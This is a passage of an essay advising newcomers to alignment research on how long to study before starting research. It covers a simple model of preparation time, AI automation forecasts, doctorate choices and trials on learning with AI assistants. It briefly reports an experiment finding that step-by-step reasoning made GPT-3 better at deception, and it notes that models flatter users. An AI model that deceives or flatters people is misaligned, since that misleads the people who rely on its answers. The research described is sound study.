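Explaining a mistake matters more than making it oneself. *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025) reviews studies of people learning from errors in someone else's work. They learned more when they read an explanation of the error, or were prompted to explain it themselves, than when they only saw it. The history of the flawed baselines for sparse autoencoders would be good material for this kind of study. The result also gives some support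 to Nanda's post-mortems, since people can prompt themselves to explain what went wrong, at least for errors they have noticed.

Newcomers may be less likely to work out experimental method on their own than any other subject. Sinha and Kapur found a small advantage for instruction first when students were learning general skills, such as changing one variable at a time. They mention earlier research that may explain this. Students may try to produce a desired outcome instead of finding out what causes it, and nothing in the problem shows them their mistake. Someone who keeps adjusting a steering vector until the text sounds happy is in the same position. This evidence is thin, but it is another reason to learn about controls and fair comparisons before the first mini-project.

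## How much preparation pays, given the time available

A newcomer who studies for another month has one month less for research. Whether the extra month is worthwhile depends on how much it improves their work and how long that work will be useful. Many people in alignment think that period could be short, because AI may soon do the research itself. A simple model can show when such a deadline should change how long a newcomer prepares. The model is made up for illustration, and nobody has measured its numbers.

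### If people learn only by studying

Suppose a newcomer has T months until their research stops being useful, and studies full-time for the first p of them. After that, they produce research at a steady rate:

q(p) = p/(p + k)

A rate of 1 is the best they could ever reach, and k is the number of months of study that would take them halfway there. With k = 3, three months of study give a rate of 0.5, six months 0.67 and twelve months 0.8, so each extra month adds less than the one before. Total output is the time left for research multiplied by the rate:

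total output = (T − p) × p/(p + k)

With 24 months available, one month of study leads to 23 × 0.25 = 5.75 units of research, six months to 12 units, and a year to 9.6.

To find the best p, compare what a little more study costs with what it gains. It costs output at the current rate, q(p). It raises the rate by k/(p + k)², the derivative of q, for each of the T − p months that remain. The newcomer should stop studying when the two are equal:

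p/(p + k) = (T − p) × k/(p + k)²

Multiplying both sides by (p + k)² gives p² + 2kp − kT = 0, and the positive solution is

p = −k + √(k² + kT)

For k = 3, the best period of study is 6.0 months when T = 24 and 10.7 months when T = 60.

### If research teaches too

Now suppose a newcomer learns a fraction r as much from a month of research as from a month of study. They start research with p months' worth of knowledge and finish with p + r(T − p), so their output rate rises from q(p) as they work.

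Because the deadline is fixed, another month of study costs them the last month of research, when they would have been at their most productive. In return, they know more in all the earlier months. Each month of research normally moves them up the curve by r months' worth of knowledge, and these steps add up to the difference between the starting and final rates. A whole month's worth of extra knowledge raises the rate in each month by about 1/r times that month's step, so the total gain is the same difference divided by r. At the best starting point, gain and loss are equal:

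(final rate − starting rate)/r = final rate

This rearranges to a simple rule:

starting rate = (1 − r) × final rate

If research teaches half as much as study, people should start once they can work at half the rate they will eventually reach. If it teaches just as much (r = 1), they should start with no study at all, since they would learn equally fast and have some research to show for it. For k = 3, the rule gives these periods of study, in months:

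| Months available | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 24 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 60 | 10.7 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

If people learn nothing from doing research, someone with five years should study almost three times as long as someone with one year. If they learn half as much from research as from study, the person with five years should study less than a month longer than the person with one. In that case, nobody should study for more than three months, even with unlimited time, because the final rate can never exceed 1 and three months of study already give a starting rate of 0.5.

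Nanda's limit of one month would be about right for someone with 24 months available (T = 24) if research taught roughly 70% as much as study. Nobody knows the true figure, but four months of study would come within about 5% of the best possible output whether research teaches half as much as study (r = 0.5) or nothing (r = 0). If r is 0.5, a newcomer who skips study loses only about 5%, while one who studies for a year loses a third. If r is 0, someone who studies for just one month loses more than half.

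### What breaks the model

The value of r is probably near zero for people who don't yet know enough to run a first experiment. Someone who can't recognise an unfair comparison learns little from making one. They should study until they know enough, however close the deadline is, and only then apply the rule.

Above the floor, r probably depends on who a researcher works with, as the link between active postdocs and students' progress suggests. A newcomer with a good mentor therefore has more reason to start early than one who works alone.

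The model also counts two mediocre results as worth one good one. In practice, a few projects account for most of the value of research. If someone who works at twice the rate produces research worth four times as much, the best period of study for T = 24 rises from 6.0 to 8.3 months when r = 0, and from 2.1 to 4.2 months when r = 0.5. This favours longer preparation, provided that study is what makes people capable of exceptional work. Slower learning (k = 6 instead of 3) has a smaller effect, raising the original figures to 7.4 and 3.2 months.

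Finally, the model treats every month of study as equally useful. It leaves out the main advantage of just-in-time learning, which is that people are better at choosing what to study once they have tried a project.

### When AI might automate research

Some forecasters sharply cut their estimates of the time available in the autumn of 2026. In November, Dwarkesh Podcast host Patel (2026) predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. His reasons for the change included AI's fast progress in mathematics and METR's conclusion, after three months inside Anthropic, that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier, mostly because of AI.

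The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an even shorter estimate that month. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They define this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In a debate published two weeks later (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), he gave a 10–20% chance that AI would improve itself explosively over the next three years through better software alone. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put this above 50% and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

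These dates refer to different events. Patel's couple of years is for AI research, while Erdil's 2040 seems to cover work in general. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) warns that when an event may be only a few years away, changing its definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. Cotra defines AI research as fully automated when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%.

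None of the definitions is specifically about alignment research. Patel expects AI research to be automated quickly because laboratories can measure whether a new method trains a better model. A score for honesty or happiness is easier to misread, so human researchers might remain useful in alignment for longer. But if powerful AI arrives before anyone has aligned it, these researchers may run out of time while they are still useful.

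Forecasters' recent record favours the earlier dates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that superforecasters, AI experts and Todd all predicted slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred, while company leaders were somewhat too optimistic. But 18 months is a short period, and someone who correctly predicts the next AI test scores may still be wrong about when a company can do without researchers.

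A newcomer who trusts Patel might set T at 24 months, and one who trusts Erdil might set it at about 160. If they learn nothing from doing research, the best period of study in the model is 6 months for the first and 19 months for the second. If they learn half as much from research as from study, the best periods are 2.1 and 2.8 months, a difference of about three weeks.

### A doctorate as a delay

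A doctorate commonly takes four to six years, so the deadline matters far more to people considering one. Yet 80,000 Hours argues that this decision does not depend much on when transformative AI arrives. One reason is that people vary so much in their fit for a particular doctorate, and jobs vary so much in impact, that a good match probably outweighs some delay. Another is that nobody knows the date, which reduces the expected harm from waiting. Its most important reason is that a doctorate is only partly a delay, because students can do useful work during it, would spend the first couple of years of any other career learning the basics too, and can drop out if time proves shorter than they thought.

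Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, gave a fuller version of this argument in 2023 in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*. Forecasts on Metaculus at the time put a 9% chance on its conditions for artificial general intelligence having already been met, and a 41% chance on their being met only after January 2029. If work became useless once the conditions were met, a six-year delay would preserve 41/91, or 45%, of a career's value. The delay would still be worthwhile if it made the person a bit more than twice as effective.

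Lawsen did not trust these forecasts and thought the assumption about later work was far too strict. The calculation also includes only the chance that some time will remain after the delay, not how much, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 45%.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord applies similar reasoning to writing a book. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord gives about a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive sooner, so the project keeps about 80% of its value. His median arrival date is 2038, but his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. When someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses it remains the best about half the time once they take AI into account. In an August 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord kept his median at 2038 but could not rule out arrival within nine months.

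People often reason as if they knew when transformative AI will arrive. Adam Gleave wrote in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024) that becoming a research lead takes around five years, which is unattractive if transformative AI is less than five years away but much more reasonable if it is ten years away. One commenter objected that "within ten years" includes next year, so people who expect transformative AI within that time may need to start research at once. Another replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible future. If a doctorate made someone's research three times as good, it would produce more value on average even if it were useful in only half of those futures.

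Uncertainty about the deadline is not by itself a reason to prepare less, because the chance of an early deadline is balanced by the chance of a late one. If AI is certain to arrive in exactly ten years, a five-year delay uses up half the time. If AI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, and a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, the same delay uses up only 29% of the expected time (ignoring retirement). The same is true of short periods of study. In the model with r = 0, the best length of study is 6.0 months for a fixed deadline of 24 months, but about 7.1 months for an uncertain deadline that averages 24 months.

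Counting a whole doctorate as preparation also makes little sense. Lawsen compares a doctorate to an entry-level research job, although the first year or two of an American one may be mostly classes. A student who joins a good research group and works on alignment from the second year is taking the research-early route, at lower pay. The forecasts should matter a great deal to someone who would instead spend five years on an unrelated topic to gain a qualification, because doing so delays their alignment research.

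A commenter on Lawsen's post argued that even if a person's suitability matters more than the date, an earlier date should still raise the bar for how suitable someone must be to justify a doctorate, so fewer people should start one. This objection seems right, and it has become stronger since 2023. If Kokotajlo's forecast is correct, a six-year doctorate begun now would probably end after AI had taken over the research, whereas under Erdil's forecast the graduate would probably have several years left. Lawsen accepted that starting a doctorate before checking whether one can get the job without it looks like a mistake.

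Another objection is that doctoral students learn slowly. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, written by someone who left a German doctorate in technical AI safety, says that students may wait months or years to find out whether a project succeeded, and often see a supervisor only once a week. It recommends direct work to anyone who mainly wants skills or credibility and thinks time may be short. But a doctoral place is often easier to get than a job at a safety organisation, so for some people the alternative is working alone, which Gleave thinks is usually worse. In his experience, doctoral students learn to include a baseline, repeat runs and report confidence intervals, and these habits are often missing from the work of people without a doctorate or close mentoring.

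Gleave does not recommend a doctorate to people who want to become strong empirical contributors, because they can learn how to run experiments more quickly by working as engineers on a good team. People who want to lead research have a harder choice, because they need about five years on any route and some will finish too late.

### Working immediately

*Stop Applying And Get To Work* draws a much more urgent conclusion from forecasts that powerful AI will arrive soon. After about seven months of applying for jobs and fellowships, its author decided that the process rewarded people for looking competent rather than being useful. The post advises readers to choose a risk, find out who is already working on it, and offer them specific help for free. It limits this advice to people who expect powerful AI soon, have struggled to find a position, can motivate themselves, and have enough money.

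Money is a serious constraint. One commenter recommended having savings for at least six months, and preferably a year, beyond what a person plans to use, and advised against trying this as a first job. Others said that most people with jobs could find four to eight hours a week, and that people supporting families should not feel pressure to resign. The author also assumes some understanding of the field, and apparently spent the first two months mainly reading. That is close to what the model gives for r = 0.5, though the author went on to campaign for an international treaty rather than run experiments.

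The stronger argument for urgency is that work done now may be worth more than the same work done later. Ord thinks AI safety is more neglected today than it will be in the future, which makes each early contribution more valuable. In the model, this would have much the same effect as a closer deadline.

Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, weighs this against how much people improve. He said in a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that an official with ten years' experience in government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. A person's ability rises over time while the value of a given piece of work falls. Todd places the best year where the two curves cross, though strictly it is where their product is highest. If ability grows by 50% in a year and the value of the work falls by a third, the two changes cancel, since 1.5 × ⅔ = 1. A student whose ability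 is growing faster than that would gain by continuing to build it, while an established engineer probably would not gain by waiting.

Todd therefore suggests that most people plan for a date slightly later than the earliest plausible one, and that younger people lean towards the later scenarios. Qureshi (2026), who conducted the interview, reports the near-term forecasts behind this advice. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that AI research would be automated by the end of 2028, and forecasters Todd had met put the chance for 2026 at about 10%.

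### How long people take to enter

Published estimates of the time people need to enter the field range from three months to several years. An 80,000 Hours adviser who has spoken with hundreds of people believes efficient, driven people from many backgrounds can make the change within three months. A research engineer advises newcomers to expect about a year. The 80,000 Hours career review allows for several years of building skills, but mentions exceptionally talented people who moved from other quantitative fields in less than a year. It also says strong software engineers could apply immediately.

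Much of the difference between these estimates comes from what they cover. The adviser's three months apply to AI safety as a whole, including policy and operations jobs, many of which require only a rough idea of what a transformer is. The adviser also suggests that people without relevant experience may first need about a year in an intermediate job. The engineer's year is for technical work and includes the job search. The career review also covers people who haven't yet learned programming or university mathematics.

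Three full-time months are about 500 hours, which would take nearly a year at ten hours a week. None of these figures comes from tracking newcomers from the day they started, and an adviser who hears mainly from motivated people may be too optimistic.

Using any of them as p, the period of study before research, would also be a mistake. A one-year transition may include six months of waiting for replies, during which the applicant could run small experiments. Someone involved in the *Stop Applying* post says they would much rather take on a person who has spent a few months trying to build useful things, even if the projects failed, than one who has spent that time on applications.

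## How AI assistants change what must be learned beforehand

A newcomer who runs small experiments while waiting for replies will almost certainly use an AI assistant, a language model that can explain material, write code or run experiments. Assistants make just-in-time learning much easier. Someone who meets an unfamiliar term in a paper can give the model the paper, get an explanation at their own level within a minute, and then ask for code to try the method on GPT-2. An agent can also run the code for someone who cannot program.

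The assistant can also finish a project without the newcomer learning anything. In the happiness exercise, an agent could do every step, write happy prompts only about weddings, and produce a graph that the newcomer sees no reason to doubt.

If an AI agent gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, a 30-step project has about a 45% chance (1 − 0.98³⁰) of containing at least one error. Better models make fewer errors, but people also give them longer projects.

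### Experiments on learning with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the trial closest to a newcomer's situation. The 52 participants were mostly junior software engineers who had used Python at least weekly for over a year but did not know Trio, a Python library for handling several tasks at once. According to a summary by Anthropic, they had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could see their code and produce a correct solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz they had known about in advance, without using AI.

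The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was largest on debugging questions. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. People without AI ran into more errors, and Anthropic suspects that fixing them was good practice. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

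That assistant answered questions in a sidebar, whereas many researchers now use agents that edit and run code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a website. Some had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

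The agent users built more accurate websites in less time but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. Students then had 20 minutes to add features without the agent. Those who had used it started from better code but did only slightly better, and they did worse once the researchers adjusted for that advantage.

*Knowledge Markers* (2026) reports that when researchers suddenly switched off the AI, 18 of the 26 novices who had worked without it could fix a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which operation finishes first, compared with 6 of the 26 who had used AI freely. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 41% of students who had used AI could not later recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the others. The failure to fix bugs is more worrying, because an alignment researcher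 can manage without remembering lines of code.

In the best-known experiment, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 1,000 pupils learning school mathematics, and published the results in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. PsyPost reports that the pupils attended a large Turkish high school and had four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. They practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chat, a version set up to protect learning, or no AI. The ordinary chat raised practice grades by 48%, but the pupils who used it then did 17% worse than the group without AI when working alone.

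The protective version gave hints and withheld answers, which prevented most of the harm. It raised practice grades by 127%, but KQED reports that its users scored no better on the later test than pupils who had practised alone.

A short session with an AI assistant can hurt people's later performance without it. In one experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 585 people worked on fraction problems, some with an AI. After it was removed, those who had used it solved 71% of the test problems, while the others solved 77%. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) puts the average harm across the first paper's trials, which had 1,222 participants, at about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

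Other evidence points the opposite way. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 standard deviations) on a test taken right afterwards without AI. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 standard deviations), though chance could more easily explain this smaller lead. Slightly more students in the AI group broke the rules on the first test, which may account for about a fifth of the first gain, but nobody broke them on the second.

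Time probably explains part of the conflict. These students all had the same 35 minutes and mostly used them, so those with AI could spend less time writing and more time reading. Learners who can stop early may do less. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports this pattern in millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform, where generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned, though the study was not an experiment.

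The effect of AI help also depends on the task. An AI's explanation of gene editing helps with a test on the subject, but when an AI writes Trio code, it does the work the engineers were supposed to practise.

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29), so AI assistance doesn't harm learning in general. But many of these experiments used AI that the researchers had restricted or adapted for teaching. The programming trials are closer to how an alignment newcomer uses an ordinary assistant.

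Nearly all of these trials used older models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Newer models probably explain things better, but they can also complete more of the work unaided, which makes it more tempting to delegate.

### Which ways of using an assistant preserve learning

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| Approach | People | Average quiz score | Minutes taken |
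|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Delegated all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started alone, then delegated more and more | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had the AI debug or check code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged about 69%, roughly the same as engineers without AI, and the other 12 averaged about 33%. People chose their own approach, so those who scored well may have been more able or more curious to begin with. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from just two people. Still, the people who kept asking the AI to fix their code were the slowest and did worst on the quiz.

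Contractor and Reyes found a similar split. Students who had AI write for them produced much better essays on the first day, but a week later, without AI, their essays were no better than those of students who had never had access. Students who used AI for explanations kept most of their gains on that later test. Participants again chose how to use the AI, and those who only delegated made up 9% of AI users, probably fewer than ten people.

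Better evidence comes from experiments that steered randomly chosen people towards one way of using the same tool. Contractor and Reyes found six. In four, steering people away from simply taking answers raised later scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the fifth, people learned no more from a tutor that withheld solutions than from ordinary ChatGPT. In the sixth, written guidance led people to paste in fewer questions but didn't raise their exam scores. Good habits probably help, but advising people to adopt them doesn't always work.

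One way to enforce a habit is to stop learners from continuing until they explain the AI's code. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) tested this, apparently in the same experiment as the race-condition test. Novices who had to explain the code scored 89% on how well their software worked, compared with 92% for those who used AI freely and 65% for those without it. The requirement therefore reduced their output only slightly.

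Asking an agent to explain code seems less useful than giving it technical instructions. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, the six agent users who asked for an explanation of the code answered 64% of the comprehension questions correctly, about the same as users who copied the task's requirements into the prompt (65%). Those who translated the requirements into technical instructions themselves scored 74%. Users who accepted edits file by file scored 78%, against 62% for those who let edits through automatically, but they already knew more about web programming at the start. All of these groups are small, and they overlap.

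People can't rely on a feeling of understanding to judge whether they have learned. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, access to AI raised students' test scores but did not change how much they thought they knew. A newcomer can test their understanding better by closing the assistant, predicting how changing one line of the code would affect the result, and then running the edited code.

### Nanda's methods

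Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor, wrote in September 2025 that his scholars from six months earlier were strikingly better than those from a year earlier, and he credited a good part of the improvement to better language models. He had no comparison group, and stronger applicants could also explain the change. He was judging what scholars produced with AI, not what they could do without it, though a mentor ultimately wants research output.

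Nanda thinks that language models struggle to beat experts but often beat novices, so newcomers should use them throughout their learning. He recommends several methods:

- Put the relevant paper, or the source code of a software library, into the model's context (the text it can see while answering) before asking about it.
- Get two answers to the same question and compare them.
- Explain a technique to the model in one's own words, with a review of the field in its context, and keep correcting the explanation until the model finds no mistakes.
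- Ask for criticism as if someone else had written the explanation, and say that it looks wrong. Models tend to flatter the person they are talking to, and this removes the reason to be polite.

He also passes on a former scholar's suggestion for people who find the coding too hard. They can ask a model for a program with empty functions and a set of tests, and fill in the functions themselves.

The third method makes the newcomer do the explaining, much like the requirement that novices explain code before continuing. With the fourth, a model told that an explanation is wrong may report a fault even when the explanation is correct. The newcomer can ask about the same explanation again in neutral words and check any disputed point in the paper.

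Nanda expected this part of his guide to become outdated quickly, and newer models have replaced the one he recommended, but the methods don't depend on a particular model. However, a newcomer now has to decide how much coding to delegate, since an agent can complete an entire exercise that Nanda set as practice.

### How much of the work AI now does

AI writes most of the code at the companies where many alignment researchers want to work. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports from Anthropic's stock market prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and that engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day from July to September as in 2024. Google's chief executive said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous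 autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

Research has not accelerated nearly as much as code output, which has grown 45-fold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic thought AI had made its AI research significantly faster, but did not yet believe it was twice as fast. Some of the code is probably of little value, and computing power and human decisions also limit how fast research can go.

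Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, describes how people and agents divided the work in an alignment project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the results. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

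Anthropic thinks people's remaining advantage over AI lies in choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust, and recognising dead ends, but even this advantage is shrinking. The company took 129 moments when its researchers had gone astray during an investigation and asked models what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session had turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. The figure for the best model five months earlier was 51%. Because Anthropic chose moments when the human had made a poor decision, the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgement overall.

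### Whether newcomers need to know less or more

AI assistants could make foundations matter less, because the assistant already has them, or more, because people still choose the questions and check the results. Hamsa Bastani, who led the school mathematics experiment, leans towards the second view. She told Knowledge at Wharton that people who use AI as a crutch may never build the basic skills they need to use it well.

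Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is the largest test of the two conclusions. It analyses about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if there was firm evidence, such as a passing test, that the person had achieved their aim.

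A background in programming made little difference to success. Of the sessions that produced code, 34% had a verified success when the user worked in a software occupation, compared with 29% for everyone else. Balepur and colleagues found that students who knew more web programming built better websites with the chatbot, but not with the agent. Both results support the view that newcomers can learn less programming beforehand.

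Knowledge of the task itself made much more difference. People rated as novices by Anthropic's classifier achieved verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for those rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, the verified success rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. The ratings concern the specific task, so an accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a program must enforce and notice when it breaks one.

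Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that goes smoothly may make the user look more expert than they are. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind and value of work, which rules out some other explanations but not this one.

However, the study may understate how much research depends on understanding. A newcomer trying to make GPT-2's output happier can get a rising graph even if the vector encodes weddings rather than happiness. Programming tasks often come with tests that would reveal a mistake, but in research someone has to devise them.

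Most of the benefit came from moving from novice to intermediate, and experts did only modestly better than people with a working knowledge of the task. This is a reason to learn the basics of a subject but not to spend an extra year mastering it.

Choosing questions and checking results may not require more textbook study, although people who argue that foundations matter more also tend to assume that they do. Linear algebra can help someone understand a proposed method but not judge whether the question is worth asking, which they are more likely to learn from projects and mentors. Checking results depends mainly on the same few subjects that the happiness exercise required, above all statistics and fair comparisons.

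AI assistants change the order in which newcomers should learn subjects more than they change how much newcomers need to learn. A newcomer can postpone learning most software libraries and much of Python's syntax. They should learn experimental method earlier, because with an agent they can now get a misleading result in an afternoon, before they have spent weeks getting to know the data.

In the model of preparation time, the best period of study was 2.1 months for someone with 24 months available who learns half as much from a month of research as from a month of study. If assistants halve the time needed to learn anything (k = 1.5 instead of 3), it falls to 1.2 months. But if that person also delegates so much that research teaches only a quarter as much as study, it rises to 2.6 months, longer than without an assistant. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a newcomer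 who plans to learn from projects has to keep doing the parts that teach them something.

A learner can reasonably write the central part of the first few mini-projects by hand, use an assistant for conceptual questions and routine code, and then delegate each kind of task once they can check the results. Someone who has computed a steering vector and tested it against a shuffled one can read an agent's version in a few minutes and notice if that baseline is missing. Continuing to write every line by hand would be a poor choice given how laboratories now work.

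## Why preparation becomes endless, and what stops it

An AI assistant can explain any topic and then suggest ten more, so newcomers who study alone have to decide for themselves when to stop preparing. *AI Engineering Roadmap* began in June 2025 as an attempt to map everything a person must learn to build systems with language models. Its author spent weeks sorting resources into the right order and built databases to track their progress, but by the time they had a perfect curriculum, they had not built any such systems. They gave up the project in January 2026 and called it a "procrastination device" because planning had felt like progress.

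That person was learning engineering, but people who prepare for alignment research describe similar experiences. These experiences have several causes, which need different remedies.

### What keeps people studying

Preparation can become endless because there is always another course to take. Rogero (2026), in *We do not live by course alone*, reports that "What courses should I take next?" is one of the most common questions from people who want to work on AI safety. Some have already taken two and are considering ARENA or MATS. Long syllabuses can also prolong preparation. *Levelling up in AI safety research engineering*, the seven-level guide from 2022, has readers choose from several lists at each level. At the software level, the minimum from every list adds up to seven resources, and the guide then gives seven additional ones.

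Study also gives a more reliable reward than research. One alignment researcher admitted to staying with familiar problems during a doctorate because finishing theorems felt good, whether or not the theorems were useful. The researcher would have felt adrift without a clear set of prerequisites to work on. A chapter takes a predictable number of evenings, while an experiment may produce nothing. If each of a beginner's one-day experiments has a one-in-five chance of giving a clear result, about a third of beginners would get none in their first five days (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Many of them might conclude that they need more study, although such a week is normal.

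Each topic also leads to others. Someone who looks up singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into simpler parts, soon meets orthonormal matrices and eigenvectors, and a rigorous textbook explains those with proofs about abstract vector spaces. If every topic leads to two unfamiliar ones, following them all back five steps gives a learner 62 topics to study (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32). Few of these affect whether a first experiment works. *Reflections on my 5 month alignment upskilling grant* is by a software engineer who thought they needed a full linear algebra course before touching PyTorch. They later called this "very far from true", though the algebra did help when they reached transformers.

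Newcomers also set the bar too high. Nanda and Smith write in *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites* that people often feel intimidated because they imagine a huge gap between the skills they have and the skills they need. They may be comparing themselves with the wrong people. The researcher with the doctorate studied analysis, geometry and topology partly because they felt in debt until they knew as much as three of the field's best-known thinkers. A career adviser suggests that newcomers ask whether the other person has been at it three times as long, and whether they are looking only at the most visible people. The software engineer found it intimidating to share a MATS cohort with at least three doctoral students from top-20 universities, but had been admitted alongside them with a degree from a university ranked around 1,000th.

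People who feel like impostors often hide their work, so they never find out whether it is good enough. 80,000 Hours' *My experience with imposter syndrome* (2022) describes how its writer, then a research assistant to the philosopher Will MacAskill, put off showing him drafts for months and missed his comments early in the research, when they would have been most useful. It is easy to mistake this kind of delay for careful preparation.

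Meanwhile, people forget what they don't use. Sweigart (2026), in *Two Pieces of Bad Advice for Escaping Tutorial Hell*, tells beginners in programming to expect days when they relearn things they have already learned once. A made-up example shows how much this could matter over a long period of study. If a learner studies one topic a week and forgets 5% of the unused ones each week, then after t weeks they remember

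topics remembered = (1/0.05) × (1 − 0.95ᵗ)

After a year they have studied 52 topics and remember about 19. However long they continue, they never remember more than 20, because by then they forget one topic for every new one they learn. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly alignment newcomers forget, but any steady rate of forgetting limits how many topics they can remember at once.

Choosing what to do can take as long as studying for it. In his guide, Neel Nanda warns academics against reading for months before writing any code. He told one reader that another common trap is obsessing over the optimal thing to do and forgetting to do anything. The reader recognised the habit. They kept following links until one article changed their mind about what to do, and then the next article changed it again.

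### Applications in place of study

Applying for positions can postpone work just as effectively. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* describes sending off applications while the number of applicants grew so fast that entry-level people could hardly get entry-level positions. Getting better at applying didn't seem to help. Each application also fed the writer's impostor feelings by making them think about how they looked to others. They felt better once they asked only whether something would be useful.

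Applicants learn little from the answers they get. Even the software engineer, who won a grant, could not tell whether they had been an obvious choice or a borderline case. A rejected applicant who gets no feedback doesn't know whether to study statistics, finish a project or apply again.

Getting into a programme can also replace doing research as the goal. In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, the same engineer writes that they had wanted to get into MATS, when they should have wanted to do good research in a particular subfield. They applied to many mentors who might take them and ended up with work that did not greatly excite them. They also spent much of the programme trying to improve their mathematics, which they later considered counterproductive because their strength was engineering. While waiting for a project, they and another fellow tested whether step-by-step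 reasoning made GPT-3 better at deception, and found that it did. The engineer found this work extremely exciting, and they had a write-up within a day or two, though their mentor asked them not to publish it.

The conditions in *Stop Applying*, such as savings and self-motivation, rule out many people. One commenter had worked for five years without a salary and used up most of their savings. Another could not afford this, so they did part-time projects while applying for paid roles. They suggested spending roughly 80% of the available time on projects and 20% on applications. The author replied that people already write applications without pay, so they could spend those hours on a project. This is a good reply to anyone considering giving up applications, but it doesn't address the risk of quitting a job.

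A person involved in the post says the approach worked when they handed an organisation that runs online resources for the field to a volunteer who had been helping competently for some time. But persistent applicants succeed too. *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* (2025) describes a late-career move into existential risk work by someone who had last applied for a job in 1994. By the end of 2024, they had spent about 740 hours on courses, conferences, 21 applications and meetings with about 140 people, and in June 2025 they reported that they had succeeded. Neither story shows how many people did the same things and failed.

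Some applications give people practice at research. People who are new to interpretability often try the research problem in Nanda's application over a weekend. Even those he rejects have run an experiment, which they would not have done if they had spent the weekend polishing a CV.

### Giving preparation an end

A list of exit tasks, which a learner completes before moving on, can replace a list of books. Unlike a reading list, which sets out what to read next, the tasks show learners when they can stop. The first two examples below come from Nanda and Smith, the third from the *Levelling up* guide, and the fourth from Neel Nanda. The last follows from the happiness experiment described earlier.

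| Subject | Exit task | Finished when |
|---|---|---|
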